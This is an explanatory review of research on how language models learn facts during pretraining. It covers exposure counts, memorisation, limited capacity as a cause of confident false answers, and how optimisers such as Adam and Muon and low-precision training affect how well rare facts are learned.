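In Chang and colleagues' runs with fictional passages, exposures to a passage helped most with sentences copied from it, less with reworded sentences, and least with statements that combined several parts of it. After ten paraphrased exposures, the gap between copied and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Repeating the passage word for word gave larger gains than paraphrasing it on every kind of test sentence, but those gains faded faster and ended at a similar level.

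### The plateau before recall

Early in training, a model may not be able to store facts about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues' networks first learned which birth dates, universities and employers were common overall. Their loss then stayed level for a long time, at the value expected of a model that has learned these frequencies but no facts about any particular person. The networks began to recall individual facts only later. The researchers tested each person's facts in wordings that the network had not seen for that person, so recall required more than repeating a memorized sentence.

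The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the number of exposures per person before recall began must have stayed roughly constant. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for one of their explanations, that a network has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details belong to that person.

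During the plateau, the network develops the attention patterns it needs for recall. To complete "Ines Maddern was born on", it has to combine the parts of the name, find what it has stored about that person, and pick out the birthday from the other details. Until these patterns form, an error in the predicted date leads to adjustments that are spread over irrelevant words instead of focused on the name. The researchers tested this explanation by training a new network that was forced to use the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new network had no plateau.

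The plateau affects a model's general ability to recall facts, not its learning of each new fact. Late in pretraining, a model already has the necessary attention patterns, so the plateau can't explain why it fails to learn a fact that appears once at that stage. It may explain why the model loses facts that appear only near the start.

As soon as the networks began to recall facts about people in the training data, they became overconfident about people who were not in it, giving too much probability to particular wrong answers.

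### Counting exposures in real text

For real facts, researchers usually count how often two names appear near each other. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* reported one of the first such results by counting documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

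Later studies counted exposures in different units of text. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counted sentences containing both names in a fact, and tested its models with BEAR, a set of questions for which a model ranks the given answers. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) counted passages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted documents for 1,197 facts in 12 languages.

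| Models | Training text | Names must share a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | Web and other text | Document | 25% correct at 10 documents, over 55% at 10,000 |
| Eight models, 172–432 million parameters | Wikipedia | Sentence | 26–33% correct below 1,024 sentences, 79–89% above |
| LMEnt models, up to 1 billion parameters | Wikipedia | Passage | 7% correct overall, 66% when the names often appear together |
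| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | Mostly English text | Document | Correlation of 0.93 between recall and the logarithm of the count |

Accuracy rises with frequency in every row, but the figures cannot be compared across rows because the tests differ. For example, ranking a list of possible answers is easier than producing one.

These counts can greatly overstate how often the text states the fact. A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% had some relevant information, and the rest had none. Gaber and colleagues suggest that this overcounting may be why models seem to learn more slowly in studies of natural text than in experiments with inserted facts.

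A count can also be too low, because a sentence like "he was born there" states a fact without naming the person or the place. Gottesman and colleagues dealt with this by marking all the references to each person, place or thing in Wikipedia, including nicknames and pronouns. Their method can distinguish Buffalo the city from its football team, but a passage can mention both a person and a place without stating the fact that connects them.

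A correlation with frequency would also appear if rare facts were simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues therefore measured how well people answered the same kind of question with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the rare facts, while models did worst on them. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but changed little on questions with few, which both versions answered badly. Frequency therefore affects recall, at least for common facts.

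### No single number of exposures

Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to the accuracy of their eight models. For the one that learned most from each exposure, a model with 360 million parameters, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{0.12}},$$

where *x* is the number of sentences containing both names.

| Matching sentences | Accuracy on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
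| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

One matching sentence adds about 7 percentage points to accuracy, which continues to rise slowly with more matches. The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts, since this model answered 85% of questions correctly when there were at least 1,024 matching sentences. But it is more consistent with gradual improvement than with a fixed number of exposures at which a model suddenly learns a fact.

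Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it did not. In English, the best threshold was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. In other languages, the best threshold ranged from 12 for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. The correlation of 0.93 therefore describes the average trend well but is a much weaker guide to any one fact.

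The timing of OLMo's progress suggests that recall depends on more than the total number of exposures. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts after roughly 209 billion tokens and improved little between then and 1.7 trillion tokens, although the number of exposures to each fact must have grown about eightfold. Chang and colleagues suggest that the interval between exposures sets a limit, which would explain the slowdown. But many of the test facts are common in English, so by then the model may already have learned nearly everything that more exposures could teach it.

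Gottesman and colleagues found exceptions among both rare and frequent facts. They tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted how often each fact's two names had appeared together since the previous test. The model learned about 8% of the facts with 1–10 such appearances and forgot about 5% of those with more than 1,000.

Some of the rare facts may have been less rare than they look, because the count covers only one 20,000-step interval. A fact that appeared five times in that interval may have appeared many more times before it. Other correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since some questions, such as those about a person's religion or the country a place is in, have only a few likely answers. The forgotten facts are harder to explain. Gottesman and colleagues point to the way the text refers to things. Among common facts, those the model got right were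 more likely to appear with both names written out in full.

Liu and colleagues also found that OLMo correctly answered many questions about facts that were rare in the language of the question. They attribute most of these answers to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. OLMo's internal representations of these facts were closer to their English versions than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. Many of the answers were continents or religions, so guessing may have helped too. Transfer seems stronger in OLMo than in Gaber and colleagues' models, perhaps because many real names look similar in different languages. Gaber and colleagues' invented names had no tokens in common between English and Arabic.

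### Text memorised after a few exposures

Language models can memorise some passages word for word after very few exposures. Eichin and colleagues used versions of Pythia with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters to study sequences that appeared at most five times in the training text. Given 32 tokens of such a sequence, the finished model could produce the next 32 exactly.

Some text seems unusually easy to memorise. An update from one of these rare sequences was better aligned with the direction that reduced its own loss (average cosine about 0.25) than an update from comparable text that the model did not memorise (about 0.18). But Eichin and colleagues selected sequences already known to be memorised, so their results don't show what share of rare text a model will remember. When they repeated the test, the models failed to reproduce 10–20% of the sequences exactly.

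A model that can reproduce a passage may not be able to use the facts in it. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from having the knowledge in a form that the model can apply in other contexts. A model that can recite Maddern's obituary from its opening words has memorised the text, but it has usable knowledge of her birthday only if it can also answer a differently worded question about it.

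None of these studies shows a model reliably answering such a question after a single exposure in pretraining. Chang and colleagues ran the closest test, using passages that appeared once in the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The correct phrases became more probable and then less so, but the researchers did not test whether the models could answer questions. Eichin and colleagues put all text with up to five exposures in one category, so their results do not isolate text that appeared once, and a different document may have stated the same facts. In Christoph and colleagues' fitted curve, one matching sentence gives a small gain that falls far short of reliable recall.

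Even when training concentrates on a small set of facts, a model usually needs many exposures to learn them. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 800 medical terms and their code numbers. Each pair appeared in the training data in five phrasings, so the model saw each pair 100 times over 20 passes. The share of codes it knew rose from 2.8% to 71.9%.

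The model learned some codes much sooner because it partly knew them already. Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. If at least one was correct, the model needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the code, or about 15 exposures. For the other terms, it needed an average of 11.4 passes, or about 57 exposures. When at least a tenth of the sampled answers were correct, a single pass of five exposures was usually enough. A model may therefore seem to learn a fact from a few exposures when it had already partly learned it in earlier training.

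### Scores on obscure facts

PopQA, a set of questions about roughly 11,000 people, places and works, is a common test of obscure knowledge. Gottesman and colleagues compared several open models on it without letting them look anything up.

| Model | All questions | Questions whose two names often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt models, up to 1 billion parameters | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8.7% | 67% |
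| OLMo, 1 billion | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 73% |

The overall scores are low because most PopQA questions concern rare facts. The LMEnt models trained on at most 4.7% as much text as the others, yet they did almost as well as Pythia and the first OLMo on common facts. OLMo 2 and SmolLM did better mainly because they recalled more of the rare facts. All of these models have under 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so their scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

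The effect of model size on rare facts is also uncertain. Among the LMEnt models, which were all trained on the same text, the larger ones did better on facts whose names appeared together in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer facts. In contrast, Christoph and colleagues found that their larger models did better on rare facts and about the same on common ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger BLOOM models did steadily better on rare facts, but the improvement was so slow that they estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well. That estimate extends a trend among models from 2022 and assumes that only size changes, so it does not predict how a later model with different data and training will perform.

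## How limited capacity favours frequent facts

A model's capacity is the maximum number of bits of information its parameters can hold about its training data. Unlike the missing-mass floor, this limit can affect facts that appear in the text hundreds or even thousands of times.

### What a stored fact is worth

Storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits of capacity, since picking out one date from 365 takes log<sub>2</sub> 365 bits. The loss then falls by up to 8.5 bits (the 5.90 nats given earlier) each time the text states that birthday. If the birthday comes up once in a million words, each bit of capacity used to store it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit per word, which matches the fact's frequency. A phone number takes more bits to store but also lowers the loss by more at each appearance, so the reduction per bit of capacity again equals its frequency.

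A model that can't store every fact gets the lowest loss by storing the most frequent ones first. In the earlier power-law corpus, the fact at rank *r* appears 1,000,000/*r* times, so the half million facts that appear only once would be stored last. If each fact takes 8.5 bits to store, a model with 850,000 bits available can hold the top 100,000 facts, which appear at least ten times each and make up 86% of all statements. Doubling the capacity adds another 100,000 facts but raises the share of statements covered only to 91%.

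### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training GPT-2-style transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random, and a work city determined by the employer. Excluding the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information.

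The researchers inferred the number of stored bits from the loss, because nobody can read it directly from a network's parameters. They added up the loss on only the words that carry facts, then subtracted the total from the loss of a model with no information about the individuals. For example, a model that gives the right date a probability of 1/2 still has 1 bit of loss, so it has stored 7.5 of the date's 8.5 bits. The calculation also includes names, since the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to real entries. Because the details are random, a model can reach a low loss only if its parameters contain the information.

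After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. The depth and width of the network made little difference. Removing the feed-forward layers had no effect on storage after 1,000 exposures but cut it by more than a third after 100. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

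The facts about a million such people, including their names, come to about 55 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's rule is that one parameter per 1.8 bits is enough for near-perfect recall, so a model with about 30 million parameters could learn them all. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

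Later measurements of the constant differ. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on uniformly random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for small transformers that memorised random labels. Both papers, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The constant probably depends on the kind of data and how training proceeds.

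These measurements come from models with nothing else to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much "junk" text, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model saw each fact 100 times, by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. A model can therefore have ample total capacity and still store few of the facts in a small part of its training text.

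### Thresholds in mixed text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using ordinary web text instead of junk. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and invented biographies, which gave five details per person in varied wordings. They tested recall by giving a model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and accepting only an exact answer.

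The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model, using 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens of training text. The exposure counts are approximate.

| Biographies' share of the text | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.44%, so at a share of 20% the model had learned nothing about the individuals. To test whether 200 exposures were too few, Gu and colleagues trained the model for 16 times as long at the same share, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy stayed near zero. The same model had recalled 58% of the details after 450 exposures when the biographies made up 45% of the text.

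The biographies were also small enough to fit in the model. At about 47 bits each, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, 320,000 biographies take up about 15 million bits, and 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

Model size had a similar effect. With the share fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy jumped above 60% once the model passed a certain size. With a larger share, the jump came at a smaller size. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold in the share, but those runs lasted only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens and used 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, respectively. The evidence is much stronger for models with less than half a billion parameters.

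Varying the number of sequences in each training step changed how many steps passed between exposures but had little effect on the results. The results depended on how often a biography appeared per token of text. This is evidence against the threshold Chang and colleagues proposed, which depends only on the number of steps between exposures.

The experiments do not rule out that the small model would eventually learn. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy rose in inverse proportion to the share, but below 40% it rose much faster. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve predicted.

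### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by analogy with packing a knapsack. Someone who wants the most valuable load starts with the items that have the most value per unit of space. For a model, the space is capacity and the value is the reduction in loss.

The biographical facts all have the same value per bit, which is their frequency, until the model has stored every one of them. Web text behaves differently. Its commonest patterns, such as basic grammar, are worth a great deal, and each further pattern is worth less than the one before. Suppose that the best possible loss on web text with *M* bits of capacity is

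$$F(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha},$$

where *C*, *A* and α are constants. One more bit then lowers the loss by *A*α*M*<sup>−α−1</sup>. The best allocation spends every bit on web text until this value, weighted by the share of web text in the mixture, falls to the frequency of the facts. From that point on, extra capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all.

For example, suppose each fact comes up once in a million tokens, so that each bit of capacity used to store it saves a millionth of a bit per token. If the next bit used for web text would save two millionths, the model should store none of the facts. With the measured value of α = 0.283, doubling the model's capacity would reduce that saving to about 0.8 millionths. The larger model should then use any further capacity to store the facts.

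It follows that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, with the biographies making up 1% of the training text. They then found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold frequency fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.15, reasonably close to the predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

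The argument also explains why Allen-Zhu and Li saw no threshold when they trained on biographies alone. If all the facts are equally frequent and there is nothing else to learn, each unit of capacity is equally useful, and the number of stored facts rises steadily with model size. The same argument implies that making each fact more frequent should help, and two remedies in the next section are based on this.

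Rules can fall below the threshold too. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. They mixed the collection with general web text, and models again went from failing to solve slope problems to succeeding as their size or the collection's share of the mix increased. A successful model saw less than 5% of the 99 million possible problems in training, yet answered 60% of random ones correctly, so it must have learned a method.

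### How training arrives at this order

The knapsack argument describes the best possible model of a given size, but it does not explain how gradual adjustments to the parameters would produce one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, suggest a mechanism based on a simple network that learns many tasks at once. In their analysis, the value of each internal feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most valuable.

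A small network makes some progress on a rare task each time it trains on an example. Updates from common tasks then overwrite that progress before the next example arrives, because the network has not fully fitted the common tasks and they still produce large updates. A larger network has nearly finished learning the common tasks, so their updates are small and its progress on the rare task accumulates.

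Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting it in a concentrated batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Between batches, narrow networks lost most of what they had learned about the task, even though they could represent a solution to it, while wide networks retained it. The researchers then inserted new tasks into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and tasks interfered with each other less in those models.

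Forgetting therefore depends partly on model size. A model may lose more of what it learned from a single exposure if common patterns have already taken up its capacity, although in the earlier experiments this loss looked like a property of training.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derive the same order from data compression theory. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, and a model of limited size compresses best by capturing the most frequent patterns first. Pan and colleagues assume that a model divides *C* bits among items of knowledge whose frequencies follow a power law, and that the error on an item shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it receives. Under the best division, the model stores roughly the most common items, up to a frequency rank proportional to *C*, and almost nothing about the rest.

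In Pan and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies, small models learned only the most frequent people, while larger models also learned less frequent ones. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives some of the figures, from a dataset of 400,000 profiles. For people who appeared only four times in the training data, a model with about 253 million parameters was correct about 40% of the time, while one with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Pan and colleagues describe their models as sufficiently trained. If that involved several passes through the data, the models were trained on each of these profiles more than four times, so the result does not contradict the evidence that learning usually takes many exposures.

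When the models had not learned the facts about a person, they generated a fluent profile with false details. Limited capacity explains why the true details were missing, but it does not by itself explain why the models generated false ones.

### Why a full model gives confident false answers

Guo and Li address that question in a setting designed to remove the other causes of error. A model is trained on every true claim, so there is no missing mass, and then has to judge whether further claims are true. It may reject any claim it does not recognise, which is correct for every claim outside the training data. A model with unlimited memory would therefore make no mistakes.

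Suppose the model must accept every true claim but may also accept a fraction ε of the false ones. Computer scientists call a data structure that does this a filter. If true claims are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the least memory it can use is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits per fact}.$$

This much is enough because a test that accepts all *n* true claims can be identified by its position in a long list of random tests, each of which accepts 1% of all claims. Any given test has a 1 in 100<sup>*n*</sup> chance of accepting all *n*, so the first one that does will be around position 100<sup>*n*</sup>. Writing down that position takes log<sub>2</sub>(100<sup>*n*</sup>) bits, or about 6.6 bits for each fact.

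The last column of the table assumes a million plausible falsehoods for every fact.

| Share of false claims accepted | Bits per fact | False claims accepted for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 100 |
| none | about 21.4 | 0 |

Each halving of the error rate requires one more bit per fact. The number of bits needed to make no errors at all grows without limit as the number of plausible falsehoods grows.

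The model needs this memory in addition to what it uses to store the answers. Storing Ines Maddern's birthday takes 8.5 bits, but to decline to give birthdays it hasn't stored, the model must also distinguish names it has learned from those it hasn't.

Rejecting some true claims makes the task cheaper. If the model may wrongly reject 10% of them while accepting 1% of the false ones, the minimum drops from 6.6 bits per fact to 5.5. Guo and Li's general theorem covers such cases and also models that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Let μ<sub>*K*</sub> be the distribution of the model's confidence scores on true claims and μ<sub>*N*</sub> the distribution on false ones. Then

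$$\text{minimum bits per fact} = \min\ \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N),$$

where the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that meet the required error rates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Separating the scores of true and false claims more sharply therefore takes more memory.

Under the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, only one strategy is best for a given amount of memory. The model gives the same confidence to all true claims and a fraction *q* of the false claims, and gives zero confidence to the remaining false claims. The fraction *q* is 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *b* is the number of bits per fact.

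This strategy is best because the loss is infinite if the model gives a true claim zero probability. The model can therefore give zero probability only to claims its memory definitely rules out. Its memory does not distinguish among the remaining claims, true or false, so they all get the same score.

For example, with 4 bits per fact and equal numbers of true and false claims in training, the best model rules out fifteen sixteenths of the false claims. It gives the remaining sixteenth a 94% chance of being true, the same as it gives every real fact. A rule that accepts only high-confidence claims therefore cannot reject these false claims without also rejecting all the facts. Adjusting the threshold after training, or adding a further check that uses the same stored information, can reduce false answers only by increasing refusals.

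The high confidence in this example depends on the balance of true and false claims in training. If false claims had a thousand times as much weight as true ones, the same calculation would give a shared score of about 1.6%. In general, some falsehoods get the same score as the facts, whether that score is high or low.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on two-layer transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. They picked 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the "facts" and trained the networks to distinguish them from other strings. Some false strings did score as high as the true ones. Judging by its scores, the middle-sized network stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Putting more weight on recognising true strings made the networks accept more false ones.

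They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 book identification numbers or random 13-digit codes, training only a small set of added parameters. Across twelve runs, the stored information was 14–22% above the minimum. Because these models were judging short codes, not writing prose, the experiments support the predicted form of the errors but don't measure how common such errors are in a chatbot.

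Guo and Li's explanation depends on memory for arbitrary facts being scarce, even in a model with billions of parameters. They argue that it is scarce because common training techniques discourage memorising, and because grammar, reasoning and other general patterns reduce the loss more and take up capacity first. Gu and colleagues' experiments support the second reason.

### Capacity as a cause of errors on recurring facts

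This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's view that errors on recurring facts have no statistical cause, because limited capacity constrains particular models rather than every possible learner. They suggested limited capacity as a cause of fabricated references.

References provide some evidence for that suggestion. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference between 0 and 1 for accuracy. They fitted the curve

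$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(a\log_{10}P + b\log_{10}S + c),$$

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across all the models and 74–94% within each of four model families. In three of the families, a model ten times as large scored 0.22–0.24 higher. A topic with ten times as many works added only about 0.08.

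Larger models do better, as we would expect if capacity were limited, but *S* is a poor measure of repetition. A topic with more papers has more mentions of the famous ones, but it also has more references to learn. The models also chose which papers to name, so the scores probably favour well-known work.

### From small models to the largest

Gu and colleagues looked for thresholds in existing models by testing several families on PopQA, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact is. Larger models knew less popular facts, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law with model size, at a different rate in each family. When they used this trend to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers, the 95% range ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. The pattern therefore holds beyond toy models, but it is too imprecise to predict which facts a particular large model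 will know.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) extends the range of model sizes further, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per parameter has improved quickly. Some models divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each word. Among these, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use, which we would expect if all the parameters store facts.

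Li's choice of questions makes the trend look smoother than it is. Li sorted them by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Refusals also count as failures, which lowers the scores of models that often decline to answer. The leading proprietary models tested by mid-2026 answered only about 22–28% of the most obscure questions correctly, and Li attributes some of those answers to lucky guesses.

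A simple extrapolation suggests that something other than capacity may be the main obstacle to learning rare facts in the largest models. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when they made up about 30% of the text and each appeared about once in 107 million tokens. A model with a trillion parameters is about 14,000 times as large. Its threshold would be one appearance in about 6.5 trillion tokens with the measured exponent of 1.15, or one in about 23 trillion with the predicted exponent of 1.28. Llama 3's training text was about 15 trillion tokens long, so the power law, taken literally, would give the largest models room for facts that appear only once or twice.

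If that were right, the largest models would lack such facts because each exposure has a weak effect. The extrapolation is far too long to rely on, and it depends on a model making the best possible use of its capacity. Li cites a 2024 estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Li's finding that recall still improves with size does not prove that capacity limits recall, because size has other benefits. Chang and colleagues' larger model gained more from each exposure, and Huang and colleagues' larger networks forgot less between exposures. To separate these effects, researchers would need to control how often facts appear in a very large model's training text, but the largest model in these controlled pretraining experiments had 6.9 billion parameters.

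## Training methods that make rare facts easier to learn

Kalai and Vempala suggested that better learning algorithms might remove errors on facts that the training text contains. An algorithm could do this by learning more from each exposure to a fact. Developers can also add exposures, or drop some facts so that the model learns the others. None of these methods adds facts that the text lacks, so none lowers the missing mass.

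### Why plain gradient descent neglects rare items

An optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to update a model's parameters. A parameter's gradient measures how much the loss changes when the parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so items that contribute more to the average loss cause larger steps.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a deliberately simple problem. Each item *k* has its own parameter *w<sub>k</sub>*, which should reach zero, and the item's loss counts in proportion to its frequency π<sub>*k*</sub>. After *t* steps of size α,

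$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate α is much larger than 1/π<sub>1</sub>, where π<sub>1</sub> is the frequency of the most common item. When α equals 1/π<sub>1</sub>, the most common item reaches its target in one step, but an item a thousandth as frequent takes 693 steps to get halfway.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models for most of the past decade, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Kunstner and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which an item's frequency appears in both the gradient and the divisor and cancels out, so every parameter moves equally far in each step.

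The same contrast appeared in real networks. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They also altered a set of handwritten-digit images so that half the images belonged to ten common classes and the other half to about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about the rare classes. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling did not cause the problem.

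These experiments tested rare words and image classes, not facts. They also compared Adam with a method that language model developers had already abandoned. The exposure counts in earlier sections mostly come from models trained with Adam or a close variant, so they probably already reflect its advantage.

### Muon and associative memory

Adam adjusts each parameter separately. This works well if a rare item has its own parameters, as in the simple problem above, but a language model stores many facts in the same matrix of parameters. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, computes the update for each matrix as a whole.

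Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, explain why this might help with rare facts. They describe part of a language model as an associative memory, a matrix *W* that turns a key into a value. The key is a vector that represents a subject and an attribute, such as Ines Maddern's birthday, and the value is a vector that represents the answer, 9 November. A matrix that stores *K* facts can take the form

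$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i\,k_i^{\top},$$

where *k<sub>i</sub>* is the key of fact *i* and *v<sub>i</sub>* is its value. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying *W* by any key returns exactly the right value.

Early in training, the gradient for such a matrix is roughly a similar sum, with each fact weighted by its frequency. Muon removes most of this weighting. Any gradient matrix *G* is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength *s<sub>j</sub>*, and Muon sets every non-zero strength to 1:

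$$G = \sum_j s_j\,a_j b_j^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{step} = -\eta \sum_j a_j b_j^{\top},$$

where η is the learning rate. In practice, Muon applies this to a running total of recent gradients and uses a fast approximation.

Wang and colleagues prove that the choice of optimizer strongly affects how well a one-layer memory learns rare facts. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and 200 of them account for 80% of all mentions, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. If one large step of gradient descent raises the correct answers for the common facts to 99% probability, those for the rare facts reach only about 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. One step of Muon can bring all 1,000 to about 99%. A simplified version of Adam learns the facts as evenly as Muon if the network represents each fact with different coordinates, but if facts share coordinates,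 it can learn some much less well than others.

The proof uses the gradient over all the data, but each pretraining step uses only one batch of text. If Maddern's obituary appears in a single batch, her birthday contributes to one gradient and then fades from Muon's running total, so Muon can do little to weight it as heavily as Einstein's.

To find out which parts of a model benefit from Muon, Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps. The loss on held-out text was 3.924 with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content gave 94% of this improvement, while using it only for the matrices that determine where attention goes gave 9%. This fits the explanation, because earlier research had found that models store associations in the first group of matrices.

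They then trained a model of the same size to answer questions about invented people. According to the paper's appendix, there were 32,768 people, and the number of training examples per person followed a power law. One person had 196,608 question-and-answer pairs, while half had six each. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all learned the most common people almost perfectly. On the rarest people, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did much better than Adam. Most of Muon's advantage remained when the researchers used it only for the matrices that store associations.

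Muon therefore seems to reduce the number of exposures a rare fact needs, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. It marked an answer correct if the first token was right, so "February" could be enough for a birthday. Muon also learns faster in general. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it reaches the same validation loss as Adam's standard variant in about half as many steps. This may explain some of its lead on rare facts, and comparing the two optimizers at equal loss would help separate the effects. Either way, this speed gives developers a reason to adopt Muon, and the *Guide* lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it.

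### How numerical precision changes the exposures needed

Lu and Zhang varied the numerical precision of training instead of the optimiser. They trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. One version used 16-bit arithmetic, and the other emulated NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Both saw the same facts in the same order. Lu and Zhang's exposure multiplier is the number of exposures one training method needs to reach a given level of recall, divided by the number another method needs.

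| Training text | Increase in validation loss with 4-bit training | Exposures needed, relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 0.5% | 1.32 times |
| Biographies mixed into web text | 2% | 1.52 times |

A fact that needs 100 exposures in web text with 16-bit training would need about 152 with 4-bit training. Part of the gap comes from using 4-bit arithmetic during testing. When Lu and Zhang tested both versions with 16-bit arithmetic, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

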